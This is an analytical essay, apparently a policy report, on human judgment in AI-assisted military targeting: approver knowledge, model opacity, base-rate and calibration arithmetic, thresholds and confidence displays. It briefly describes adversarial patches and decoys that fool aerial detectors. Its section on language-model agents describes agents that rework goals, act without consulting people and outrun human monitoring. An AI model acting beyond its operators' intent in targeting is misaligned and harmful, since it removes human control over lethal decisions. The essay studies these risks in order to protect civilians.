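|---|---|---|---|
| Time for review | Seconds | Days | Often weeks for the pattern, minutes for the location |
| Likeliest serious error | Taking an aircraft for a missile | Relying on old information about the site or its neighbours | Taking an ordinary life for a fighter's |
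| Where most judgment belongs | Before activation | In the file on each target, then a last look | In separate evidence about this person |
| If checks are incomplete | Narrow the settings or keep the system off | Postpone | Refuse |

People can't review each incoming missile in any depth, but they can decide where the defence operates, which speeds and altitudes count as a threat, which air routes cross the area and who may switch the system off. Wood and Rebera give incoming missiles and drones as their example of a limited set of targets for which a commander might delegate the whole targeting cycle. The case for light review holds only while the sky is free of crewed aircraft. If an airliner diverts into the area, the commander's decision involves people as well as objects, and the settings need to be reviewed again.

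With a fixed site, the staff have time to answer all four questions properly and to consult people who disagree. But a correct answer can go out of date, or the staff can study the target closely and overlook the building next door. In the Iran war, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab that stood beside a naval base. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation might help with such problems, for instance a routine check against public maps that flags anomalies for a person to examine. That seems right for fixed sites, because the check takes little effort and a false alarm takes up only a few minutes of an analyst's time out of several days.

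The hardest case is a person nominated from behavioural data. Blanchard and Bruun describe how a system can nominate someone because their pattern of life correlates with that of other suspected targets, who may themselves be only suspects. A driver, a relative or a baker may visit the same houses and call the same numbers as a fighter. The approver has no object such as a truck to identify, and video may show only a man walking down a street. They should know not just that his score is high but which behaviours produced the nomination, roughly how many uninvolved people would fit the same pattern, and what separate evidence exists of what he has done.

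Urgency is often misleading, because the pattern may have taken weeks to build up and the rush begins only when his phone appears at a known address. The staff could have used those weeks to look for an innocent explanation. They may not have been inclined to, since a misclassification is likely to go unnoticed when it agrees with what people already assume, as Greipl argues.

### Whether an approver must be able to explain the model

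A fifth requirement, that an approver be able to explain how the model works, would rule out nearly every modern system if taken literally. Wood and Rebera, building on work by Jenna Burrell, call a system opaque in practice when a user lacks the skill or time to trace its millions of connections, and opaque in principle when nobody could trace them. They hold that virtually all models trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways, which means that the developers could not meet the requirement either.

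A more reasonable version requires the system to give reasons for each output. This is the aim of explainable AI, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, pursued in a research programme. In a description that the Lieber Institute quotes, DARPA promised systems that would explain their rationale, characterise their strengths and weaknesses and convey how they would behave in future. There is a strong case for this, because without reasons an approver can't tell whether the model recognised the truck by its rail or by the farmyard, which might have appeared behind most of the launchers in its training pictures. It is also hard to set sensible restrictions on a system when nobody can foresee its mistakes.

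The opposing view is that tested reliability and practical judgment can be enough. A force can measure how often a model errs without knowing why, and people can learn how it tends to behave by working with it. Wood and Rebera compare a skilled operator to an animal handler, who reads small cues in an animal's behaviour without a theory of its brain. In one of their examples, an opaque system flags an unarmed person as a threat. A human reviews the footage, sees no weapon and goes no further, catching the error without needing an explanation for it.

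Their default is not to deploy an opaque system at all. They treat judgment as a finite resource that fatigue and overload use up. In their example, a commander watches an adversary mobilise aircraft and ground units, with no shots fired and no declaration of hostilities. She can handle the present threats, but expects to be overwhelmed if the enemy opens another front. Only then should she consider handing some tasks to an opaque system, and only after looking for transparent software or spare human staff. She shouldn't use the system without at least a minimal understanding of how it functions, what mistakes it might make and how severe they could be. If she understands it only a little, she should confine it to a small area and a short period.

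This has several problems. The commander has to judge how much judgment she has left, and exhaustion impairs her ability to do so. Wood and Rebera reply that superiors should know their subordinates and take the decision away from anyone unfit to make it. That is sensible, but it assumes that the superior is less tired. They also picture judgment as a meter that runs from 100 to 0, and conclude that a commander who delegated properly should end the day near 0, since otherwise she delegated too much. That looks like a poor rule for a war, because it leaves her little judgment for an emergency in the evening.

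The comparison with an animal handler also has a weakness. Handlers find out when they have misread the animal, but an operator whose force records a destroyed drilling rig as a destroyed launcher will wrongly conclude that the identification was correct. A supplier may also replace the model before anyone has learned much about it. Reliability figures help only if the tests resembled current conditions, and even then they describe average performance, not whether the model has identified a particular vehicle correctly.

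Resolving the dispute depends largely on whether the approver can check the output in some other way. The reviewer in the footage example could, and so can an analyst with a clear picture of a truck. In those cases a well-tested opaque model is acceptable, because a person can confirm or reject its conclusion on separate grounds. When a nomination comes from behavioural data, there may be nothing else to check, and then an approver who can't find out what the model relied on has no basis for agreeing. Wood and Rebera themselves treat explanations as a useful complement to judgment and one imperfect layer of safety among several. An explanation can be wrong too, so it needs testing like any other output.

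An approver should therefore be able to explain the decision, but doesn't need to explain how the model works. For example, someone who knows nothing about neural networks could give a good explanation by saying, "I approved because the second pass showed the rail, and the model's known problem of confusing rails with masts doesn't occur from that angle."

### Agents built on language models

In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) argues that some newer systems make this standard impossible to meet. Davidovic focuses on agents that combine battlefield data and help manage operations. An agent here is a language model connected to tools such as databases and sensors. It plans steps, carries them out, examines the results and repeats until it has completed the task. It is unclear how much progress armed forces have made with such agents, but in its January 2026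 AI strategy the Pentagon calls for them in both battle management and decision support. In June, according to NDTV, Cameron Stanley announced a "network of AI agents" for commanders and promised to keep human judgment central to targeting.

The argument rests on four features of the agent. Suppose a commander types "find the launchers near the river". The agent breaks this into smaller goals and reorders them as the situation changes. It interprets conflicting evidence, such as a drone feed showing four vehicles and an intercepted request for fuel for six. It acts on its own initiative, sending another drone or accepting a weaker match without consulting anyone. It also uses memory of earlier cases, such as one last week in which tree shade changed the apparent colour of a similar vehicle.

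Each feature is useful, but together they can lead the agent to treat two trucks differently even though they look identical to the approver. The approver then can't tell whether the agent had relevant information or made a mistake. A rule about when to consult a person may not solve this problem, because the language model may also have to interpret the rule. One witness at a congressional hearing in September 2026 also warned that small changes in input can produce substantially different outputs (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

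Davidovic proposes a minimum test: human judgment must form part of the ordinary explanation of why an outcome occurred. Pressing the button isn't enough. The original truck case arguably passes, if not by much. Anyone who asks why the vehicle that scored 0.76 stayed off the screen will eventually reach the technical officer who chose 0.80. If an agent had adjusted that threshold itself in the light of last week's shade, the explanation would not lead to a person. (Davidovic's shorter version of the paper, for the company BABL AI, reaches the same conclusion without spelling out this test.)

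One objection Davidovic considers is that people exercise judgment when they build and test the agent. Davidovic replies that an agent which reworks its goals as circumstances change can end up so far from those people's intentions that the intentions no longer explain what it did. Another objection is that people can monitor the agent. Davidovic replies that no person could follow so much processing in real time, so the monitor would have to be another AI tool, and the people supervising that tool would be judging whether software was working properly rather than whether the truck was a launcher.

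The remaining objection is that a human still makes the final decision. Davidovic answers with an analogy. A police officer tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves an alibi. The prosecutor then charges an innocent person. The officer's selection of evidence explains the error, even though the prosecutor made the final decision.

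The analogy is good, but it doesn't show that the problem is unique to agents. Staff officers have always selected what a commander sees, and in the truck case the word "probable" disappeared with no agent involved. A prosecutor can also ask for the whole file. Whether an approver can do the same depends on how engineers build the system. They could log what the agent searched and discarded, and rerun a case with the agent's memory frozen to see whether the result holds. They could also write the rule for consulting a person in ordinary code that no language model interprets, which is close to one of Davidovic's recommendations.

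So the argument succeeds against an agent that chooses the evidence and leaves no usable record of its choices. It is weaker against one that summarises a fixed set of documents, if the approver has access to them and time to open them. Davidovic regards a ban as unrealistic and accepts that human judgment can still reduce some risks, such as errors in object recognition. The main recommendation, to stop treating a human signature as a central safeguard where it can't serve as one, holds even if engineers can solve part of the problem.

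### Dividing the knowledge and training for it

No single person can know all of this, and Wood and Rebera don't expect commanders to match developers' technical knowledge. A workable division would make the operator responsible for knowing how the system behaves and its current settings. The analyst would know the target and the evidence. The lawyer would know the legal tests and the assumptions inside the casualty estimate, because a legal opinion based on a bad estimate is unreliable. The commander would weigh the consequences and need to know enough about the other subjects to notice when an answer was missing.

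What a person needs to know about a system depends on their rank. A senior commander may use a general account of its abilities to decide whether to field it, while a unit leader can consider which team members know it best.

The risk in any such division is that the team knows something the approver doesn't. In the truck case, the analyst knew about the doubt and the technical officer knew about the threshold, but neither fact reached the approver. Each specialist should pass on their conclusion and the main reason it might be wrong, and the approver should be able to contact the specialists before deciding.

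Bode also warns about the common practice of assigning people and machines the tasks each does best. This practice assumes that their strengths stay fixed, but the new division of work creates new weaknesses. For instance, people have well-documented trouble staying vigilant, so an approver whose only task is to watch for rare errors has a job that people do badly.

Training should include the system's failures as well as its successes, since an operator who has seen only correct detections can't learn what a doubtful one looks like. It also has to be repeated when the model changes. The witness at the September hearing called for specialised training for targeting and intelligence staff, which is better than general AI awareness training because they handle the evidence. Staff also need regular practice without the software. Wood and Rebera hope that using opaque systems only when necessary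 will preserve skills. But they concede that commanders may always hand over the same task first, and that they have no sure remedy if the skill for that task is lost.

Some of the knowledge needed for training already exists. According to KJZZ, an Arizona public radio station, officials on six of the ten projects in the Government Accountability Office review said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operational conditions. An approver needs a summary of those risks that is short enough to remember. Officials also told the auditors that better access to expertise would help them apply the responsible-AI guidelines. But the auditors thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the vacancies in the office that helps to teach those guidelines.

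## Turning a confidence score into a usable probability

An approver who knows that the model confuses folded masts with launch rails still has to judge how likely it is that this truck is a launcher. The summary page gives a score of 0.87, but that need not mean an 87% chance that the model is right. The last layer of a typical image classifier converts its raw outputs into numbers between zero and one that add up to one across the possible labels, but this step does not make the numbers match how often the model is right. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) gives the example of a network whose scores for whether a picture contained a vehicle were too close to zero and one.

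When a supplier advertises a 95% detector, the figure may be the share of launchers it found in a test, not the probability that a flagged object is a launcher. Such a detector could still be wrong about most of the objects it flags.

### Base rates and Bayes' rule

The *detection rate* is the share of launchers that the detector flags. The *false alarm rate* is the share of all other vehicles that it flags. *Precision* is the share of its flags that are right, which is what an approver looking at one flagged truck needs to know. Precision depends heavily on the *base rate*, which is how common launchers are among everything the system examines.

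Suppose a detector examines 10,000 vehicles, 20 of which are launchers. It finds 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 2% of the other vehicles. It therefore produces 19 correct flags and about 200 false ones, so only about 9% of the flags are right. If 2,000 of the 10,000 vehicles were launchers, the same detector would produce 1,900 correct flags and 160 false ones, and about 92% would be right. The approver would see the same box and label in both cases.

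Bayes' rule gives the same result in a form that is easier to extend:

> odds after the flag = odds before the flag × (detection rate ÷ false alarm rate)

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. With 20 launchers among 10,000 vehicles, the odds before the flag are 20 to 9,980, or 1 to 499. The flag multiplies them by 0.95 ÷ 0.02, which is 47.5. The new odds are 47.5 to 499, or a probability of about 9%. With 2,000 launchers, the odds start at 1 to 4 and end at 47.5 to 4, or a probability of about 92%.

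The same arithmetic applies to a score. Suppose half the vehicles in the test pictures were launchers, and outputs that scored 0.95 there really were right 95% of the time. Those are odds of 19 to 1. On a road where one vehicle in 500 is a launcher, the odds fall to 19 to 499, and the same score means a chance of just under 4%. (This assumes that launchers and other vehicles look the same in both places.)

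The staff aren't given a base rate, so they have to decide which population the truck belongs to. It could be every vehicle in the province or only the heavy trucks on a road where intelligence has placed a rocket unit. That choice can change the answer more than improving the model would. When the staff can't settle it, they can run the calculation twice, with a low and a high estimate. If between one vehicle in 500 and one in 50 is a launcher, the chance that a flag is right lies between 9% and 49%, so even at the high estimate the flag alone can't justify a strike.

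### When a second source helps

If a second source of equal quality also flags the truck, and its errors are independent of the first detector's, the odds rise by another factor of 47.5, which takes the probability from about 9% to about 82%. If the second source examines the truck and does not flag it, the probability drops from about 9% to about 0.5%.

Independence here means that, among vehicles that are not launchers, the second source is no more likely to misidentify those that the first misidentified than the others. Two cameras that both view the truck from above are not independent, because a folded mast could cause the same error in both. Radio emissions are a better second source if someone can trace them to the truck and not just to the area.

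| 20 launchers among 10,000 vehicles | Correct flags | False flags | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 19 | 200 | 9% |
| Second source agrees, independent errors | 18 | 4 | 82% |
| Second source agrees, but repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| Second source reuses the same data and always agrees | 19 | 200 | 9% |

The third row is probably the most common in practice, and it is much closer to the bottom row than to the independent case. An approver who sees two green ticks cannot tell which row applies unless the file records where each source got its data.

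Running several models on one picture doesn't solve this. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, trained five classifiers from different random starting points on the same image features and averaged their outputs. The averaging did not counteract the loss of reliability when simulated cloud and other faults degraded the pictures. The forty boxes on the road out of the garrison raise a similar problem. They all come from one model under the same lighting, so whatever made it misidentify one vehicle may have made it misidentify many.

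### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and observed accuracy. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be right. They found that a small network of an older design was close to calibrated. A 110-layer network was more accurate on the same pictures, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. They suggest that once a large network classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly, training can still lower the network's error score by raising its confidence.

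The usual measure is *expected calibration error*, or ECE. Engineers sort the outputs into bins by score, compare the average score in each bin with the share of outputs that were right, and average the gaps:

> ECE = Σ (n(b) ÷ n) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

The sum runs over all bins, and n is the total number of outputs. For each bin *b*, n(b) is the number of outputs, acc(b) is the share that were right and conf(b) is their average score. Suppose one bin has 60 outputs with an average score of 0.90, and 45 are right. The other has 40 outputs with an average score of 0.60, and 24 are right. The gaps between accuracy and average score are 0.15 and zero, so the ECE is (60/100) × 0.15, or 0.09.

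That average hides the fact that the whole error is in the high-scoring bin, whose outputs are the most likely to reach an approver. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues describe a companion measure that reports the largest gap in any bin. Pooling different kinds of object can also hide errors. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) tested detectors for self-driving cars and averaged the results by class so that common objects would not outweigh rare ones. A force that cares about launchers should ask for their error separately.

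For detectors, the calibration measure compares confidence with precision, so it doesn't count objects the detector missed. A well-calibrated model may still be useless. A model that gave every vehicle the base rate as its score would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not distinguish a launcher from a drilling rig.

Engineers can often repair poor calibration without retraining the model. In temperature scaling, they divide the model's raw outputs by a single number, chosen using labelled examples held back from training. Guo and colleagues found this surprisingly effective, but the method relies on later pictures resembling the labelled examples.

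### What happens in new conditions

That assumption regularly fails in war. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon et al., 2025) lists urban layout, road networks, vehicle types, lighting and camera angle among the differences that make aerial vehicle detectors perform worse in a new place.

Weather can be as damaging. *Multiple Distribution Shift* (Ngu, Taparia and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector trained on simulated aerial pictures of a city in clear weather. Some of the co-authors are from West Point and the US Defense Department. The detector's precision was 0.75 in clear weather but fell to 0.50, 0.35 and 0.16 on three sets of pictures that mixed effects such as fog, snow and dust. Detectors trained on one kind of bad weather did better on the same sets, with precision between 0.40 and 0.63. Rules that discarded suspicious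 detections restored much of the clear-weather model's precision, but the model then missed somewhat more objects.

Real military pictures are harder to find, but Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), from European research institutes and defence firms, had access to some. Their *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* tested publicly available detectors on footage of tanks, armoured vehicles, cars and people in France and Norway. On small objects seen from the air, no model exceeded 10% on average precision, a measure that combines finding objects with avoiding false alarms. The scoring was strict, and some detections lost marks because the box left out a tank's gun barrel. The models also hadn't been trained on military pictures, so a force with its own data should do better. The result is still a reason for caution about targeting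 software built on public models.

A drop in accuracy is easier to manage if confidence drops with it. Lehmann and colleagues tested whether it does, using 16 image models on satellite and aerial scenes. As simulated cloud thickened, the models' average accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.34 and finally to 0.15, but they remained overconfident. Contrary to what a buyer might expect, models pretrained on satellite or aerial images became more overconfident than those pretrained on everyday photographs. A model's calibration on clean images also poorly predicted its calibration under cloud.

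In a common safety arrangement, the model handles the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. This arrangement can't catch the model's confident mistakes, because the person never sees them. Any plan to save staff time by reviewing only low-scoring target nominations has the same flaw.

Recalibration still helps in new conditions, but less. Beemelmanns and colleagues tested a camera-based detector whose calibration error was 8.6% in normal conditions and 13.0% under simulated faults and bad weather. The best standard recalibration method cut the error to 3.0% in normal conditions, but only to 7.4% in bad ones. The researchers' own method, which adjusts the confidence when an object looks unlike those in the training data, did slightly better in bad conditions, at 7.2%. The gain was larger when they calibrated a detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore, where their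 method's error was 3.6%, compared with 5.1% for the best standard method.

An enemy can also change conditions on purpose. *ARMOR* (2026) tests patches designed to deceive aerial detectors. In drone footage of a car park, the patches lowered the confidence score of even a detector trained to resist them, from 0.90 to between 0.71 and 0.73. In the truck case, where the threshold was 0.80, a score that low would have taken a vehicle off the screen.

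Decoys work the other way, by creating false alarms. Suppose 40 of the 9,980 other vehicles are dummy launchers good enough to fool each of the two independent sources 95% of the time. The share of doubly confirmed flags that are right then falls from 82% to about 31%. The sources' errors are still independent on ordinary trucks, but the same decoys now tend to fool both sources.

Civilians change their behaviour without meaning to deceive anyone. After an evacuation order, families may drive at night in convoys, carry spare fuel and share phones. A model trained on peacetime data could classify this as military activity. If this raised the false alarm rate from 2% to 6%, precision in the original example would fall from 9% to 3%. The scores on the screen could look the same as before, so nobody would see the change there.

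Reliable recalibration needs labelled examples from the new conditions. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors in unfamiliar settings, describes recalibration without them as difficult. In a war, getting labels means finding out what the flagged vehicles really were. A force that uses its own damage assessments for this may make the calibration worse, because a destroyed drilling rig recorded as a launcher would count as a correct detection and raise the estimated precision.

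### How much a test can establish

A test result has an uncertainty of its own, separate from the uncertainty about any one truck. If a detector is right in 90 of 100 trials, its long-run accuracy could reasonably be anywhere from about 83% to 94%. This is a 95% interval, meaning that the method used to calculate it captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. The calculation here uses Wilson's formula, in which *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of trials and *z* is 1.96:

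> [p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

If the detector is right in 900 of 1,000 trials, the interval narrows to between 88% and 92%. More trials reduce the uncertainty about the detector's accuracy, but they don't show whether this truck is a launcher, which requires a better look at the truck.

Measuring a false alarm rate precisely takes an especially large test. Suppose the 2% rate in the worked example came from two mistakes on 100 ordinary vehicles. Its confidence interval would run from about 0.6% to 7%. With 20 launchers among 10,000 vehicles, the share of flagged vehicles that are launchers could then be anywhere from about 3% to 26%. A staff officer who quotes 9% without giving the size of the test therefore makes the estimate sound more precise than it is.

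The formula also holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. A hundred frames of the same five trucks count for far fewer than a hundred independent trials. Liezenga and colleagues' 654 aerial frames, for instance, came from only 13 videos at one site. More trials in clear weather do not reduce the uncertainty about performance in fog.

### Choosing a threshold

Even with well-calibrated probabilities, someone has to decide how high a probability must be before the system shows a vehicle to a person. A lower threshold finds more launchers and raises more false alarms. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, express the choice as a single number, λ, the number of false alarms a user would accept to avoid one missed object. If *p* is the probability that a detection is real, showing it costs 1 − p false alarms on average, while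 hiding it costs p misses, each worth λ false alarms. The system should therefore show it when:

> p ≥ 1 ÷ (1 + λ)

If the scores in the truck case are true probabilities, the threshold of 0.80 implies a λ of 0.25. The technical officer in effect decided that one false alarm was as bad as four missed launchers. That is hard to defend when checking a false alarm on the display takes a minute of an analyst's time. A commander willing to accept 19 false alarms to find one more launcher would have set the threshold at 0.05, and someone would have looked at the vehicle that scored 0.76.

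The officer may not have known this was the choice. Engineers often tune a detector to maximise its F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate. For Taylor and colleagues' road-scene detector, this corresponded to accepting about 1.8 false alarms for each miss avoided, although maximising F1 sounds like a neutral technical aim. Maximising the F2 score, which gives more weight to finding objects, corresponded to accepting about 6.2.

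The same threshold can produce more errors when conditions change. On the same road scenes, a threshold that kept misses to 20% on clear days missed between 28% and 36% of objects at night. Getting back to 20% meant accepting between 43 and 117 false alarms per picture, too many for any analyst to work through. The detector never registered between 11% and 18% of objects, so no threshold could recover them. A threshold can also fail badly on new data. *Have I Seen Enough* (2026) tested a signal meant to indicate when a video model has enough evidence to answer. On an outside benchmark, the signal was right 14% of the time with its old threshold and 87% of the time with one chosen for the new data.

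Engineers can measure these trade-offs, but the commander must choose between them because the choice depends on matters the commander is responsible for: what a missed launcher could do tonight, how many false alarms the analysts can check properly, and what happens to the vehicles on the list. The commander should set the threshold knowing the expected number of each error, and reset it when conditions change.

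The rule works for deciding what people should look at, but it should not decide what they attack. It treats the two errors as exchangeable at a fixed rate, and the law does not let a commander trade a certain number of drilling crews for a launcher. If a truck has an 82% chance of being a launcher and another pass could feasibly settle what it is, the duty to verify requires that pass. In Airwars' fictional account, the system labels anyone who scores seven or more out of ten as a member of the enemy force, and journalists have reported cut-offs of a similar kind in Gaza. Whoever sets such a cut-off also determines roughly how many civilians the system will label as fighters, but can't know that number without a false alarm rate.

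### The objection to putting numbers on these judgments

Some legal scholars distrust this approach. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, accepts that decision support can sometimes help protect civilians, but warns that it may reduce proportionality to computation and push aside the ethical and legal reasoning that the rule requires. In a longer article, *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (2026), Dorsey traces the habit to the Vietnam War and argues that it could make civilian harm seem normal.

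History partly supports the objection. In Vietnam, US forces rated their control of villages with a data system that relied on subjective and sometimes manipulated reports, so the ratings looked far more reliable than they were. US forces later used limits on expected civilian deaths to decide which strikes to refer to senior officers. These limits can also mislead, because a commander who works with a limit of ten every day may come to regard nine deaths as acceptable without asking whether a smaller bomb or a later strike would have avoided them.

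People make estimates whether or not they write them down. An analyst who labels a truck "launcher, probable" has some chance in mind, but a colleague may read "probable" as 55% or as 90%. Writing down a figure, such as 70%, makes it easier for the force to check later whether about 70% of the trucks given that figure were launchers. It also makes it easier to ask where the estimate came from and whether two sources shared the same video. Someone who has never done the base-rate calculation is likely to assume that a detector that finds 95% of launchers is right about 95% of the trucks it flags.

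Both positions are right about different questions. A probability is a good way to express doubt about a fact, such as whether the truck is a launcher, but whether the harm to a family would be excessive is a legal judgment. The danger Dorsey describes is greatest when people start using a figure produced for the factual question to settle the legal one, for example when they report "82%, two civilians expected" up the chain of command as though it were a finding that the strike is lawful.

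A written number is easier to check only if it is based on evidence. For a person nominated as a target from behavioural data, the staff may not know what share of the people the system examined are fighters, or how often it flags people who have nothing to do with the fighting. Without these rates, they cannot turn the score into a probability. The file should record that nobody has measured the rates.

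## Showing confidence and operational context to operators

The base-rate calculation only helps approvers who see it, so someone has to decide what to show on the screen. In the earlier worked example, about 9% of flags were right, but the test was so small that the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 26%. A designer could present this in five ways.

| Format | What the approver sees | What the approver still has to work out |
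|---|---|---|
| Single percentage | "9%" | 9% of what, and how firmly anyone knows it |
| Range | "3% to 26%" | Whether the range describes this truck or the test |
| Verbal grade | "Highly unlikely" | What chance the writer had in mind |
| Natural frequency | "9 in 100 such flags were right" | Which flags count as "such" |
| No score | A box and the label "launcher" | Everything |

(Printing the model's raw 0.87 is a sixth option, and a bad one.)

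### What the experiments support

The evidence for choosing between these formats is weak. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people accepted an AI's good advice and rejected its bad advice. Twenty of them used novices. Changes to the display or procedure helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. Military evidence is scarcer. Kahn and colleagues tested West Point cadets, but they varied a sentence about how well tested the adviser was, not the format of a score. The other results in this section come from students, online volunteers, hospital staff and civilian officials, so a force should treat them as ideas to test on its own operators.

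Natural frequencies have the best support, which comes from *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024). Fifty people with no training in diagnosing skin cancer judged whether each of 15 pictures showed cancer. After each judgment they saw an AI's answer, which was right in 12 of the 15 cases, and could change their own. One group saw no confidence figure, and the others saw a raw percentage, a calibrated percentage or a calibrated frequency. For example, the frequency display might show that in 100 similar samples the AI would call 72 benign and be right about 51 of them. Among people who disagreed with the AI, those who saw frequencies were more likely to switch to its answer when its confidence was higher. For those who saw either kind of percentage, the size of the number made no detectable difference. The frequency display also contained more information than the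 others, so its format may not fully explain the result.

There was no evidence that showing a confidence score, in any format, helped people resist confident but wrong advice. When the AI was wrong and the participant had started with the right answer, the participant switched to the wrong one in 8 of 18 cases with no score, 12 of 24 with the raw percentage, 14 of 23 with the calibrated percentage and 12 of 21 with frequencies. There were too few cases to rank the formats.

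Showing a confidence percentage can also change people's behaviour without improving it. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast-cancer diagnosis, found that people trusted the AI less and agreed with it less when it displayed low confidence. They also took longer to decide and performed slightly worse.

Ranges are harder to read than designers tend to assume. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, showed 16 hospital staff, most of them ward managers, a forecast of how many nurses each shift would need. A shaded band marked the 95% range, and a button opened an explanation that a wider band meant a less certain forecast. Participants identified the days that needed action almost perfectly. When asked which days had the most or least certain forecasts, they scored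 between 0.28 and 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Their confidence in their decisions fell from 5.0 to 3.9 out of 7 when the band appeared. Lower confidence can be a sensible response to an uncertain forecast, but participants often couldn't tell which forecasts were uncertain.

Verbal grades are standard in British intelligence, where analysts use a fixed vocabulary called the Probability Yardstick. For *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) interviewed UK analysts and officials and ran a simulated crisis with senior decision-makers. They recommend that analysts receive the detailed error rates, reduce them to measures of accuracy and consistency, and combine these into a single confidence rating that feeds into the usual vocabulary. The recommendation is based on what officials wanted, and the researchers did not test whether readers understood the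 grades. A single rating may suit a minister who is weighing a dozen sources. It suits an approver less well, because the approver needs to know the reason for the doubt to decide whether to request another drone pass over an old picture or talk to someone who knows a badly tested model.

The experimental evidence on words attached to individual outputs is better. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, had 210 adults read records of a game in which an AI chose puzzle pieces from a person's descriptions. Most participants could not see the piece the AI had chosen and had to decide from its message whether to accept the move. About 36% of the moves were right.

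| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message plus a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with an expression of doubt on moves the researchers knew were wrong | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with doubt expressed whenever the model's own uncertainty was high | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and the board itself | 65% | 30% |

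The second row is the most useful for targeting because any force could copy it. Describing the piece cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points and barely changed acceptance of right ones. For the truck, the equivalent is to replace "launcher" with "truck with a long folded frame, seen from above". The third row depends on knowing in advance which moves are right. When the model's own uncertainty determined which moves were presented with doubt, people rejected many right moves and still accepted half the wrong ones.

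Poelitz and colleagues also found why the models' uncertainty was a poor guide. When they added similar-looking pieces to the board, errors rose from 19% to 50%, but the models' reported uncertainty barely changed. The models tended to choose a lookalike with nearly as much confidence as they had in the right piece. A launcher and a drilling rig seen from above pose the same kind of problem, although OpenAI has since released newer models than the three in this test.

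Leaving out the score avoids false precision, but a label alone can be just as misleading. The participants who saw only the original message accepted right and wrong moves at almost the same rate.

A sensible default is therefore to show a natural frequency, such as "9 in 100 such flags were right", next to a plain description of the object, with the range available to anyone who opens the detail. Apart from any psychological benefit, a frequency requires someone to have counted how often such flags were right, and it prompts readers to ask which 100 flags were counted. A percentage can come straight from the model's last layer. If nobody has counted, the display should read "not measured".

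### Whether operators can learn to correct a score

Format would matter less if operators learned from experience how far to trust the number. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can do this. They recruited 200 people online and gave each 50 trials. In each trial, coloured dots moved on a screen for one second. An AI then named the colour with the most dots and gave its confidence to the nearest 10%, and the participant judged whether it was right. There were equal numbers of each colour, so looking harder didn't help. The AI was right half the time, so participants could do better than chance only by learning how its confidence related to its accuracy.

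Each participant worked with one of four AIs. The typical confidence figures here are midpoints calculated from the settings in the paper.

| AI's confidence | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
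| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People corrected for overconfidence quickly. They accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers at first and 19% by the end. The reversed AI, which was more confident when it was wrong, was much harder to correct for. In that group, 44% of participants failed to learn, meaning they did not get above 60% accuracy in the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

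Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model in which people adjust the displayed confidence on a log-odds scale:

> log(v ÷ (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c ÷ (1 − c))

Here *c* is the confidence score on the screen and *v* is the person's own estimate of the chance that the AI is right. Baseline trust, *b*, raises or lowers every estimate. Sensitivity, *w*, is how strongly the person reacts to differences in the score. Someone with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 takes the score at face value.

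The average participant started with *b* at 0.60 and *w* at 0.69. A displayed confidence of 50% makes the last term zero, so this person would think the AI about 65% likely to be right. After 50 trials with the overconfident AI, *b* fell to −1.9 and *w* rose to between 2.7 and 2.9. The same person would then think the AI about 13% likely to be right when it displayed 50%, but still almost certain to be right when it displayed 90%.

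After each trial, the person compares what happened with what they expected. If *g* is 1 when the AI was right and 0 when it was wrong, then:

> change in b = α × (g − v)
>
> change in w = β × (g − v) × log(c ÷ (1 − c))

The learning rates α and β differ between people and depend on whether the AI was right. Suppose a new user sees a score of 90%, thinks the AI is 89% likely to be right, and finds out it was wrong. At the average rates for the overconfident group, the next time the user saw a score of 90%, they would think the AI was 82% likely to be right. In the reversed group, successful learners ended with a *w* of about −2, which means they had learned to treat higher scores as a sign that the AI was less likely to be right. Those who failed ended with a *w* near zero, which means they had stopped using the score.

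The whole process depends on *g*. Participants learned the correct answer immediately after every trial, which operators seldom do. Without an outcome, there is no error to learn from, so *b* and *w* do not change. A wrongly recorded outcome is worse than none. If a destroyed drilling rig is recorded as a launcher, for example, the operator learns from a 1 that should have been a 0.

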